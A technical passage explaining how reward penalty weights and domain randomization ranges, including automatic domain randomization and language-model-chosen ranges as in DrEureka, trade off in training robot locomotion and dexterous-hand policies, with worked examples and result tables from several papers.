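Raising the task weight and lowering the fall penalty have the same effect here, because the reward has only two terms and only the ratio of their weights matters. Both are easy to try, but a small change can make an overly cautious robot reckless. The change is gradual if a fall forfeits the reward for speed. With C = 2 in that version, doubling the weight on speed raises the best speed from 0.4 to 0.9, and the robot then falls on 21 percent of floors.

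A real reward has more terms to trade off. TOCABI's reward for forward speed has a weight of 1.2, while the weights on body height, orientation and roll add up to 5.0. If every positive term can reach 1, forward speed accounts for only about 9 percent of the available reward. A steady error of 0.265 m/s instead of 0.201 m/s lowers the total by about 0.16, out of roughly 13. Under uncertain physics, a policy can therefore give up some speed and lose little reward. Raising the weight of 1.2 would increase that loss, but might also make the gait less steady or the footfalls harder.

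If random motor strength makes the robot sluggish, lowering an effort penalty is a more targeted remedy, because that randomization already discourages large commands. It is also less likely to reward falls than lowering the fall penalty. But the effort penalty may also protect the motors or gears. Laikago's reward had no penalties to lower, so this remedy was not available there.

Heavier penalties suit a robot that has become reckless or over-exerts itself. Over-exertion occurred in some robots trained with wide ranges in DrEureka, a project that used a language model to choose rewards and ranges. The penalties also make the robot slower, and if they are heavy from the start of training, it may learn to stand still, as RMA's robot did.

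Changing how training combines the draws can sometimes remove the need for a heavier fall penalty. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that, like EPOpt, gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones, by an adjustable amount. In the friction example, this works if a fall forfeits the reward for speed. A robot that considers only its worst floor then chooses a speed of 0.4 without any fall penalty. It does not work if the robot keeps that reward and C is 2, because running at 2.8 and falling still earns 0.8 on every floor, including the worst one.

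### Changing the randomization

Narrowing the ranges recovers speed without changing the reward, but the engineer has to know which conditions are safe to leave out. Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics first and then randomizing only around what remains uncertain. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) does this with a four-legged robot carrying a 4.7 kg payload. It estimates the robot's physical parameters from measurements, trains with ordinary ranges, and compares the result with a version that uses nearly doubled ranges. It lists the reward weights by task, with no separate set for the doubled ranges.

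Measurement takes time on the hardware, and the estimates can become outdated when the payload or the floor changes. An easier option is to leave some parameters out of the randomization entirely, as the latency-only test on Laikago did. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang and colleagues chose which parameters to randomize for each robot. They randomized joint friction on one Atlas humanoid because its ankle linkage tended to stick.

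An engineer can also keep the same randomization ranges but introduce them later in training, as *HuMBLE* did with rough ground to protect the style of the walk. If the randomization then stays on until the end, the final objective is the same as without the delay. The delay can help training reach a better policy, but if a slow gait earns more reward on average than a fast one under the final randomization, the delay does not change that.

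Cha and colleagues replaced most of the random parameters with added torques that varied with the robot's state. They left half of the simulated robots undisturbed because this was necessary for learning a proper gait. At a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, these policies averaged 0.83 m/s, compared with 0.42 m/s for policies trained with the reference ranges. The paper lists a single reward for all methods, so this points to a large gain in speed without new weights. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the paper also reports an error of only 0.201 m/s for the same ranges and command, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.42 m/s.

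### Letting the policy estimate the physics

A policy that receives the friction as an input can run fast on rough floors and slow down on slippery ones. In the friction example, this raises the average speed from 0.4 to 1.6 with no falls, which is far better than any change of weights achieves. The fall penalty C still matters, because if it is only 2, this policy will run at 2.8 and fall on the slipperiest sixth of the floors. Doing so earns a reward of 0.8, which is more than it would get by walking safely there.

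Real policies have to infer the physics, which usually takes more training. RMA, for example, uses a second network to do this. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) gives the policy information about the current physics and also adapts the randomization ranges. It reports better performance both immediately after transfer and after further training.

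The drones did not benefit in this way. Ferede and colleagues gave the controller its recent commands, its recent states, or the true physical parameters, and none clearly improved the reward. The result for the true parameters is surprising because that controller did not have to estimate anything. The researchers suggest that longer training, different settings or another way of presenting the parameters might be needed. Until someone tests these changes, we cannot simply attribute the drones' loss of speed to missing information.

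### Telling a timid robot from a reckless one

Average reward can hide the difference between these problems. In the friction example with C = 2, a robot that moves at a speed of 0.8 on the narrower range and never falls scores 0.8, and so does one that moves at 2.8 on the wider range and always falls. An engineer therefore needs to record speed and falls separately, for both easy and hard draws. Lee likewise advises tracking individual reward components and testing on both the nominal robot and parameter settings left out of training.

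A single training run is also weak evidence that a new weight has helped. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) found that the worst-case scores of policies trained with domain randomization varied greatly between random seeds. On one version of a simulated four-legged robot, the normalized score averaged −0.43, with a spread of ±0.96. An engineer who retrains once with a heavier fall penalty could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better weight.

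## What does automatic domain randomization change about the reward?

With manual randomization, an engineer chooses the randomization ranges, trains a policy, and adjusts the ranges or the reward weights if the robot moves too cautiously or too aggressively. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) sets the ranges during training based on the policy's performance. The reward formula stays the same, but the ranges now depend on the reward weights, because the weights affect how well the policy performs.

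### How the ranges grow

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced ADR at OpenAI to train a five-fingered hand. Training starts in a single simulator, with every parameter at a value calibrated on the physical hand. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random, and either the lower or the upper edge of its range.
2. Fix the parameter at that edge and draw all the others from their current ranges.
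3. Run an episode and record how many goals the policy reaches, such as turning the cube to a target orientation.
4. When an edge has 240 results, average them and clear the record.
5. If the average is 20 or more, move the edge outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the edge inwards by 0.02. Otherwise leave it.

About half of the episodes test an edge this way, and the others draw every parameter from its range. The policy learns from both.

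The step of 0.02 applies to a setting λ, which the simulator converts into physical units. The sliding friction of the Rubik's cube, for example, is its default value times e^λ. If λ currently ranges from −0.50 to 0.50, friction ranges from 0.61 to 1.65 times the default.

- At the upper edge, the policy averages 23 goals. The edge moves to 0.52, and the highest friction rises to 1.68 times the default.
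- At the lower edge, where the cube is slippery, the policy averages 8 goals. The edge moves to −0.48, and the lowest friction rises to 0.62 times the default.

After these two updates, the range is as wide as before but has shifted towards rougher cubes. ADR can therefore move a range away from conditions the policy handles badly, even if the real cube is slippery.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the total amount of randomization as ADR entropy. For d parameters it is

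H = (1/d) Σ log(upper edge − lower edge)

in units called nats per dimension. In the example, friction contributes log 1.00 = 0 at first, log 1.02 ≈ 0.02 after the first update, and 0 again after the second. An entropy of 0 means that the ranges have a geometric average width of 1. The measure ignores difficulty, so a wide range for a harmless parameter counts as much as one for a parameter that makes the robot drop things.

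### A reward with three terms

The reward for the hand was short:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At every step | Previous distance from the goal minus current distance |
| On reaching a goal | +5 |
| On dropping the block or cube | −20 |

The first term adds up to the net progress toward the target. A block that starts 1.5 radians from its target and ends 0.4 radians away earns 1.1, whatever path it took. The policy therefore can't exploit this term by rocking the block back and forth, which earns almost nothing. The penalty for a drop is as large as four goal bonuses, and a drop also ends the episode, so the policy can't reach any more goals.

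Akkaya and colleagues took their reward unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 system, which turned a block and was trained with manually chosen randomization ranges. The reward has no terms for torque, joint speed or abrupt commands, but it lacked them before ADR existed, so ADR did not make them unnecessary.

Other parts of the system served some of the purposes that penalties serve elsewhere. The team manually set each motor's torque limit as low as they could while the hand still reliably reached its commanded positions. They found that this prevented breakages better than their automated methods. They also enlarged a pulley in the wrist, which more than tripled the life of a tendon. The policy could choose among only 11 sizes of movement for each joint.

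### What the block experiment compares

Akkaya and colleagues tested ADR on the 2018 task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, takes too long, or reaches 50 targets. They ran ten trials per policy on the real hand.

| Ranges | Training time | Entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
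|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.8 days | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1.0 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2.0 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longer run | Extended | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, longest run | Extended | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42.0 |

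The fairest comparison is between the policy trained with manual randomization ranges and the late ADR policy. They share the same reward, network, training settings and training time, and they score about the same in simulation. On the real hand, the ADR policy reached about five times as many targets. Evidently, a policy trained with the same three-term reward can transfer well or badly, depending on the physics it trains on.

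The manual ranges were out of date, though, because the team had tuned them for the 2018 hardware and did not retune them after changing the hand and the simulator. The original 2018 policy had averaged 18.8 successes but achieved only 4.0 on the new setup. The factor of five is therefore ADR's gain over outdated manual ranges, and carefully retuned ranges might have done much better than 2.7.

The three shorter ADR results also come from different points in one run, so the policies with wider ranges had trained for longer. The two longer runs also used more computing power. A second experiment separates some of these effects by training policies from scratch at four fixed widths that ADR had found. In simulation, the policy with growing ranges reached good performance much sooner than any of these, and wider fixed ranges took longer to train. Part of ADR's benefit therefore comes from starting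 with narrow ranges. The researchers did not run the fixed-width policies on the real hand.

Wide ranges did not slow the hand, although they slowed some of the robots in the previous section. On the real hand, the late ADR policy took 4.5 seconds per success. The policy trained with manual randomization took 31.7 seconds, presumably because it often got stuck. The policies had memory, so they could adapt to the physics of each episode instead of using one cautious style for every episode.

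These experiments don't show whether ADR makes penalties unnecessary, because no version of the reward had a motion penalty to remove. They do show that a reward with few terms can transfer as ADR widens the randomization ranges, given suitable hardware limits and a good simulator. On a simplified Rubik's cube, modelling the fingers better in simulation raised the average from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3, in ten trials each.

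### How a penalty can hold back the ranges

ADR evaluates the policy by the goals it reaches, not by its total reward, so a penalty doesn't directly affect the test. But a penalty changes the policy's behaviour, and if the policy then reaches fewer goals at the edge of a range, the edge stops moving. This is an inference, since Akkaya and colleagues did not vary the reward.

The one-step problem used earlier for effort penalties gives an idea of the size of the effect. A policy sees an error x and commands u = −cx, a motor of strength m delivers mu, and training minimizes the average of

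(x + mu)² + r u²

where r is the effort weight. Let m vary uniformly between 1 − h and 1, so that randomization only weakens the motor. Suppose ADR increases h for as long as the weakest motor still removes at least 60 percent of the error. For a given range, the best response is

c = E[m] / (E[m²] + r) = (1 − h/2) / (1 − h + h²/3 + r)

The range stops growing when c(1 − h) falls to 0.6. Solving for h gives

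h = (0.9 − √(0.33 + 0.72 r)) / 0.6

| Effort weight r | Weakest motor in the final range | Final command for an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% of full strength | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | 69% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.68 |
| 0.67 | 100% (the range never opens) | 0.60 |

A heavier effort penalty here produces a gentler policy that has seen much less variation, because the penalty keeps the randomization range narrow. If that policy then fails on a robot with a weak motor, the engineer may wrongly blame the randomization. Without the penalty, the policy gives larger commands to make up for weak motors as the range widens, until it overcorrects by 31 percent when the motors are at full strength. Widening the range in this case therefore creates a reason to penalize effort.

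A drop penalty could have a similar effect on the hand. Suppose turning the block to its goal earns about 6, counting progress and the goal bonus, and the hand drops the block with probability q. If the policy ignores later goals and the drop penalty is 20, the attempt is worthwhile when 6(1 − q) exceeds 20q, or when q is below 23 percent. A penalty of 60 lowers that limit to 9 percent. At the edge of a range, where drops are common, the policy might then hold the block still until time runs out. It would reach no goals, and ADR would narrow the range.

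Some penalties should help the ranges grow instead. In the earlier example of a joint with delayed commands, an action-rate penalty favoured a weaker correction that stayed stable at longer delays, so a policy trained with it could pass ADR's test at those delays. A penalty's effect on a range depends on how it affects success at the range's edge. An engineer can check whether a penalty helps or hinders by plotting each edge over time for two values of the penalty's weight.

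### Choosing what counts as success

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, come closest to testing this feedback. Their method, DORAEMON, replaces the edge tests with an explicit optimization problem:

maximize the entropy of the distribution, subject to: probability of success ≥ α

They usually set α to 0.5, so the policy may fail in up to half of its episodes. After each batch of training, the method looks for a wider distribution that is close to the current one and keeps the estimated success rate above α. It estimates this rate by reweighting existing training episodes, so it needs no separate tests. If success has fallen below α, it first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest success rate, which may be narrower.

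The designer also has to define success. In six simulated benchmark tasks, Tiboni and colleagues count an episode as a success if its total reward exceeds a threshold. For a one-legged hopping robot, they compared thresholds of 1400, 1600 and 1800 without changing the reward. A lower threshold allowed performance to drop further, so the method could widen the distribution more.

A penalty would make this kind of test harder to pass. If it subtracts 200 points per episode from the current policy's reward, the policy needs 1800 from everything else to pass a threshold of 1600, just as if the threshold had been raised by 200. The hopping experiment therefore suggests that adding penalties would lead to less randomization, unless the designer lowers the threshold to match. The policy could also learn to avoid the penalty, which the experiment doesn't cover.

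On a real robot arm, Tiboni and colleagues defined success differently. The arm pushes a box whose centre of mass it does not know, and the reward is

−d² − log(d² + 0.01)

minus a penalty on large joint accelerations, where d is the distance between the box and its target. An episode succeeds if the box ends up within 3 cm of the target. They chose this definition because a sensible threshold is hard to set for a reward with several shaped parts. It also keeps the acceleration penalty out of the success test, so the penalty can only affect the ranges through the arm's behaviour.

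They varied 17 parameters and trained ten policies with each method. Each policy made three attempts on the real arm.

| Randomization | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Final distance on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed at the full width | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| ADR | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

None of the ten policies learned anything useful when trained on the full ranges from the start. Growing the ranges gradually solved much of the problem without extra reward terms to guide the arm towards the box, which an engineer who saw only the first result might have thought necessary. Reward terms that guide early training are therefore more plausible candidates for removal under an adaptive scheme than the acceleration penalty, which Tiboni and colleagues included for smooth and safe motion.

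On the pushing task, the policies generalized best when the randomization ranges were of intermediate width and got worse as the ranges approached their limits. Tiboni and colleagues therefore kept the best policy from each run instead of the last.

### Motion penalties beside ADR in DeXtreme

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, repeated OpenAI's block task with a cheaper four-fingered hand and their own version of ADR. Unlike OpenAI, they penalized motion in three ways:

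| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1/(d + 0.1), where d is the angle to the target | +1.0 |
| Position | Distance of the cube from a fixed point in the hand | −10 |
| Action size | Squared size of the command | −0.001 |
| Action change | Squared change in the joint targets | −0.25 |
| Joint speed | Squared speed of the joints | −0.003 |
| Goal | Bonus for reaching the target | +250 |

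The action-change penalty is large enough to matter between goals. If the targets of all 16 joints jump by 0.4 radians, the penalty for that step is 0.64, compared with the 0.60 that the rotation term gives when the cube is a quarter turn from its target. But the goal bonus is much larger, and cancelling it would take about 13 seconds of such jumps.

Handa and colleagues also smoothed the commands with a filter, which they made stronger on the real hand to keep the hardware from breaking and the cables from burning, though cables still sometimes burned. OpenAI had relied on torque limits and coarse action choices instead. Both teams used ADR, so the difference in their rewards must come from something else, perhaps the hardware or Handa and colleagues' continuous commands.

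Their version of ADR starts from ranges chosen by hand, and each parameter has its own step size. It widens a range at an average of 20 successes and narrows it at 5. Some of the ranges grew a lot:

| Quantity | Initial range | Range after ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the cube, relative to default | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Motor effort, relative to default | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Constant delay of commands, in steps | 0 | 0 to 1.5 |
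| Chance of an extra delay at each step | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.31 |

The motor-effort range grew only towards stronger motors. This fits the one-step example, where weak motors are the hard case and an effort penalty makes them harder. It does not confirm the explanation, because the method also lets designers set a fixed limit on either end of a range, and such a limit could have kept the lower end at 0.9.

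On the real hand, the ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes in three sets of ten trials on different days. The policy with manual ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. A few very long trials, including one with 112 successes, raise the ADR averages. The medians are closer, at 14.0, 20.5 and 12.0 for the ADR policy and 14.5, 9.5 and 9.5 for the manual one. The ADR policy also trained longer, for 60 hours compared with 34.

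Handa and colleagues noticed that their best policy trained with manually set ranges moved slightly more smoothly and naturally than the ADR policy. They report this informally, without measurements. Still, if wide ranges were a good replacement for smoothness penalties, the ADR policy should have been smoother.

They also point out that ADR tests the parameters one at a time and does not model how they interact. This limits how well it can suppress exploits. Suppose an exploit fails only when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range and delay is in the highest tenth. If training draws the two independently, the exploit still works in 99 percent of ordinary episodes. With the gains and losses from the earlier deterrence example, the required penalty weight falls only from 0.25 to about 0.247.

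### Later robot hands

Robot-hand projects since then have kept tying the randomization ranges to success, but their rewards differ widely. In *DextrAH-RGB*, Singh, Allshire and colleagues (2024) used only four reward terms to train an arm and hand to pick up unfamiliar objects. Three terms reward moving the hand to the object, lifting the object, and bringing it to a target position, and the fourth penalizes curled fingers. They describe this reward as simpler than the one in the system they built on.

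Their ADR moves every parameter together, in equal steps, towards final values that the designers choose in advance. It therefore determines only when the ranges widen, not how far.

The short reward also depends on the controller between the policy and the motors. The policy outputs a target for the palm and fingers, and the controller computes a motion that avoids collisions and stays within limits on joint position, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The controller smooths sudden movements, so the reward needs no separate term for smoothness. But the earlier system used the same controller with a more complex reward, so the controller alone doesn't explain the simplification. Singh and colleagues changed several training settings at the same time.

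One of these changes slows the hand, as a speed penalty might otherwise do. Early in training, the controller moves the hand fast, which helps the policy explore. As performance improves, ADR doubles the controller's damping, which slows the hand to a speed that suits the real robot.

*ADEPT* (2026) describes training for several hand tasks with 50 such steps, each triggered when the success rate exceeds 0.4. Its reward formula still contains finger-curl and lift terms, but both have a weight of zero. The remaining terms are for approaching the object, with a weight of 1, and reaching the goal, with a weight of 5. Policies that start from scratch and policies that start from earlier training use the same weights.

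The same steps also make the task harder by tightening the allowed error from 5 cm to 2 cm and, in a peg-insertion task, by gradually moving the goal from a point in the open to the hole. An easy early goal can guide the policy much as a lift reward would, so the absence of such reward terms is not good evidence that randomized physics made them unnecessary.

*LUCID* (2026) learns hand skills from videos of people and gives each simulated robot a difficulty level from 0 to 10. The level rises after a successful episode and falls after a failure, and the average level over all robots sets the width of the adaptive ranges. The reward keeps a penalty of weight −0.05 on large actions and one of −1.5 on finger positions far from a default. The finger penalty applies while the hand approaches and releases the object but not while it manipulates it, which removes one way the penalty could reduce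 success and keep the ranges from widening.

*EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the DeXtreme task to test a new way of exploring hand movements. It reports how far ADR widens the ranges during training, and it also compares the final policies at one fixed level of randomization, −0.5 nats per dimension. A comparison of reward weights would also need a fixed level, because under ADR a policy with a lighter penalty may train on harder physics, so its training score can look worse even if it is the better policy.

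### Raising penalties and ranges together

In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), each simulated legged robot has a coefficient between 0 and 1 that multiplies both the randomization ranges and the penalty weights. The coefficient increases by 0.01 if the robot completes an episode without falling and keeps its average velocity error below 0.4 m/s. Otherwise it decreases by 0.01. At a coefficient of 0.6, a penalty with a final weight of −0.01 has a weight of −0.006, and the ranges are at 60 percent of their final width.

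The coefficient stops rising on average when half of the episodes fail. If a penalty is too heavy for the robot to keep up with its commands, the shared coefficient falls. This automatically lightens the penalty, but it also reduces randomization that may not have caused the problem. OpenAI's version of ADR would only narrow the randomization ranges and leave the penalty unchanged.

This scheme raises the penalties as it widens the randomization ranges, which makes sense if the main concern is to let the robot learn to walk before training gets difficult. If randomization simply replaced penalties, a designer might lower them instead. Because one number controls both the penalties and the ranges, the scheme doesn't show how heavy the penalties need to be once the ranges are wide.

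A more recent scheme for four-legged robots puts the reward into the test for widening the ranges. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, divide the randomized physics into seven groups, such as motor strength, payload and contact, and widen one group at a time. The policy has to pass two checks before a wider range becomes permanent:

- Under the new physics, it must stay up long enough and follow its commands closely enough.
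- Back under the physics of the last saved version, its tracking error and total reward must not have become much worse.

If it fails either check, training returns to the saved version and tries a smaller step or another group.

The second check lets penalties directly affect the ranges. Suppose the saved policy earned 100 per episode and the check allows a 10 percent loss. If the robot learns to brace its legs because of weaker motors, and this adds 12 to its effort penalties under the old physics, the wider range fails the check even though the robot walks just as accurately. Halving the effort weight would reduce the loss to 6, and the range would pass. Bai and colleagues do not report such a test, so this too is an inference from the rule.

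Their results concern the ranges rather than the weights. In a simulated stress test with all seven groups shifted beyond realistic values, policies trained this way on four of the groups succeeded in 36.8 percent of trials, compared with 28.1 percent for training on all seven and 14.7 percent for an ADR baseline. Policies exposed to the hardest ranges from the start fell too early to learn much. The first attempt to widen the motor strength range, after about 4,500 training iterations, failed, but the range later grew much wider once the policy had practised at intermediate levels. When a range stops growing, the policy may therefore only need more practice before the next step, rather than a lighter penalty.

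## How can weights and randomization ranges be set together?

An engineer can fix the final weights and ranges in advance and approach both gradually during training. Another method is to choose the reward first and then fit the ranges to the policy it produces. A third is to replace some weights with limits in physical units, so that the training algorithm adjusts the strength of each penalty.

### Why full penalties can keep a robot still

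When RMA's robot learned to stay in place under full penalties, Kumar and colleagues blamed the penalties on joint movement, but the ground-impact penalty may well have contributed. This penalty is 0.02 times the squared change in foot forces. If the forces are in newtons, a foot that takes on a quarter of the 12 kg robot's weight within one time step incurs a penalty of about 17, while the reward for forward speed is at most 7 per step.

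A trained robot can soften the landing. If the same force builds up evenly over five steps, the total penalty falls to about 3.5. But an untrained robot slams its feet down without getting anywhere, so it incurs the penalties and earns almost no reward. Standing still also earns no reward but incurs very little penalty, so the easiest improvement for the robot to learn is to move less.

Kumar and colleagues solved this by starting with very small penalty weights and raising them on a fixed schedule, a strategy they took from Hwangbo and colleagues' 2019 controller. During the same training run, they linearly increased the variation in mass, friction and motor strength. The final ranges included payloads of up to 6 kg, half the robot's weight, and friction from 0.05 to 4.5. They kept the difficulty of the bumpy terrain constant throughout.

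### Why the order matters

A small example shows why both the penalties and the ranges can cause this problem. Let a be the size of the robot's steps, from 0 to 1. On a floor with enough grip, the robot earns 3a² − 2a³ for speed, so very small steps earn almost nothing. It pays a movement penalty of wa on every floor, and on a share q of the floors it slips and earns nothing. The average score is

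(1 − q)(3a² − 2a³) − wa

For very small steps, the penalty outweighs the reward, so a slightly smaller step scores better. Training that makes small improvements will therefore shrink the steps to zero unless they start out large enough.

| Penalty weight w | Floors where the robot slips (q) | First step must exceed | Final step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
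| 0.5 | 40% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 40% | No step is large enough | 0 |

With w = 0.5 and slippery floors from the start, the robot learns to walk only if it happens to try a step of at least 0.17. If training begins without a penalty or slippery floors, a step of any size is enough. The robot reaches full-size steps, then shortens them to 0.91 as the penalty rises and to 0.83 as the randomization range widens. It ends up walking under the same reward and physics that would have kept it still if used from the start.

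A schedule cannot fix the combination in the last row. With w = 1.0, the robot walks on the narrow range but stops once the range includes enough slippery floors. If a robot never starts to walk, a gentler start may be enough, but if it walks and later stops, the final penalties are probably too heavy for the final ranges.

### Touching a cube without disturbing it

The same difficulty arises when a robot has to handle an object. In *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot*, Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues (2026) trained the four-legged ANYmal to flip a 40 cm cube and turn its layers with its front feet. An accidental turn can spoil the rest of the solution, so they penalize unintended motion of the cube and its layers. But an untrained robot can hardly touch the cube without causing such motion, and a full penalty could teach it to avoid the cube. The penalties therefore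 start at zero and grow during training, while the ranges for the robot's starting position, its joint angles and the friction between layers expand.

Amiet and colleagues also vary the layer friction within an episode, to discourage the robot from turning a layer with a single hard push. On the real cube, a turning layer resists with about 4 newton-metres of torque. A single push that gives the layer 6.3 joules would turn it 90 degrees at that resistance, but only 72 degrees at 5 newton-metres. During the first stage of training, the policy receives the randomized physical properties, presumably including this friction, so it could match the push to the friction if the friction stayed constant. When the friction changes during the turn, a sustained push is more reliable than a single hard one.

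In addition to randomization, training used a reward that gives credit for sustained turning force, caps the credit for progress in a single step, and penalizes excessive speed. The finished system solved the cube three times on the real robot, each time using about 30 skills and repositioning moves over 8 to 9 minutes.

### Testing the two schedules separately

The clearest evidence on scheduling comes from Magnus, Arenz and Bohlinger, in *Investigating The Influence Of Curriculum Learning On Quadrupedal Parkour*. They trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to climb boxes in simulation. The box grows from 2 cm to 45 cm as the difficulty level increases from 0 to 1. The level rises by 0.005 when the robot completes the course and falls by the same amount when it fails.

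The level can also scale the penalties and the randomization ranges, like the shared coefficient in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*. Magnus and colleagues compared all four combinations, each trained for 3 billion steps:

| | Full ranges from the start | Ranges widen with the level |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalties from the start | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Penalties grow with the level | 0.69 | 0.93 |

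The numbers are the average final levels, which correspond to boxes of roughly 32 to 42 cm. Widening the ranges gradually raised the final level by 0.15 with full penalties and by 0.24 with gradually increasing penalties. Increasing the penalties gradually made almost no difference with full ranges but added 0.07 when the ranges also widened.

These levels are not quite comparable. A robot at level 0.93 with both schedules trains with 93 percent of the penalties and ranges, while a robot without schedules trains with the full penalties and ranges at every level. Magnus and colleagues also tested the finished policies on boxes of fixed heights. Near 45 cm, both policies with widening ranges clearly beat the two with full ranges, so the way levels work does not fully explain the benefit of widening the ranges.

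The argument for growing the penalties depends more on training time. The run with both schedules levelled off after about 1.35 billion steps, while the run that only widened the ranges was apparently still improving after 3 billion. Growing the penalties without widening the ranges also sped up early learning, but the advantage did not last. This fits the step-size example, in which a light penalty mainly helps the robot find its first useful movements.

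The experiment changes when the penalties reach full strength, but the target final weights are the same in every run, so it can't show whether the wide ranges would have allowed lighter penalties at the end. A follow-up could keep both schedules and halve one final weight at a time.

A schedule tied to success has a practical advantage over RMA's fixed schedule because it does not make training harder before the robot is ready.

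### A language model that writes the reward and the ranges

Schedules still require someone to choose the final weights and ranges. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, gave both choices to the language model GPT-4. Their main test was to make a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, run at 2 m/s. The method has four steps:

1. The model receives the simulator's code, the task and a safety instruction, and writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one and returns the results, and the model writes improved versions.
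2. The system tests the policy from the best reward in altered simulators, changing one physical parameter at a time. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. The model receives these feasible ranges and chooses which parameters to randomize and how widely. It produces 16 different sets of ranges.
4. The system trains new policies on each set with the same reward, and the researchers try them on the real robot.

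The safety instruction asks for a steady torso at a height of 34 cm, smooth leg movements, small changes of command and joints that stay within their limits. The resulting reward multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

r = exp(−|speed error|) × exp(−5 |height error|) × exp(−5 |tilt error|) × (1 if all joints are within their limits, otherwise 0) × exp(−0.1 |change of command|)

The numbers inside the exponentials act much like weights. A torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward by the same factor as running 0.5 m/s too slowly. Because the terms multiply, a jerky command reduces the reward by a smaller amount when the robot is already doing badly, which may help early in training. The reward also can't become negative, so the robot never gains by ending an episode early.

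The next table shows how some of the ranges narrowed in one example.

| Parameter | Values searched | Feasible range | Range the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift of centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength, relative to default | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
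| Push (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

### Should the ranges depend on the reward?

Ma and colleagues argue that the ranges should depend on the reward, because the reward determines which conditions the policy can handle. The friction example from the section on heavy randomization, in which a robot falls if its speed is more than twice the friction coefficient, supports this. If the reward leads the robot to move at 0.8, it can cope with friction down to 0.4, but if a heavier weight on speed leads it to move at 1.6, it needs friction of at least 0.8.

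They tested the ranges on a 5-metre indoor track. Every version except the first two used the reward with the safety instruction.

| Reward and ranges | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and ranges designed by people | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Reward without the safety instruction, no randomization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Ranges designed by people | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
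| Full feasible ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within the feasible ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| Model's choice without feasible ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Model's choice within feasible ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| Model's choice within feasible ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The average of 1.66 m/s is fairer to compare with the other rows than the best result, since the researchers could identify the best set only by testing all 16 on the robot. The average is still higher than the 1.35 m/s that the model's reward reached with human-designed ranges. The human reward reached 1.32 m/s with those ranges, so most of the gain seems to come from the new ranges. These also covered more parameters, including joint friction and damping, so better-chosen widths may not fully explain the gain.

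GPT-4 evidently did poorly without feasible ranges because it lacked information about which values were physically sensible. Feasible ranges from a different reward might have supplied that information equally well, so the near-zero result is not strong support for fitting the ranges to the reward. In the version with that result, GPT-4 received only the parameter names, with no indication of their scale. In a similar version, it received the full search ranges, which included shifting the centre of mass by up to 10 metres, and the policies averaged 0.08 m/s. In each version, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers counted them as zero. The average of 0.09 m/s in the first version therefore means that its remaining policy ran at about 1.4 m/s.

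Ma and colleagues give friction as an example of a range that should depend on the reward. Yet their test did not narrow the friction range, because the policy passed at both ends of the search range. The narrower range of 0.5 to 5 came from the language model, whose output justified it by the surfaces a robot might meet, such as tiles, grass and dirt.

A direct test would swap the ranges between two rewards. If the human reward performed just as well with DrEureka's ranges, the ranges would not need to fit the reward closely. Ma and colleagues did not try this combination.

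### Separating the safety terms from the randomization

The reward without the safety instruction failed completely on the real robot, but that version had no randomization either. Comparing it with the full method therefore cannot show which of the two made the difference. An additional comparison without randomization isolates the effect of the reward:

| Reward | Simulated speed, no randomization | Real speed, no randomization | Real speed with the model's ranges |
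|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0.00 m/s | Not tested |
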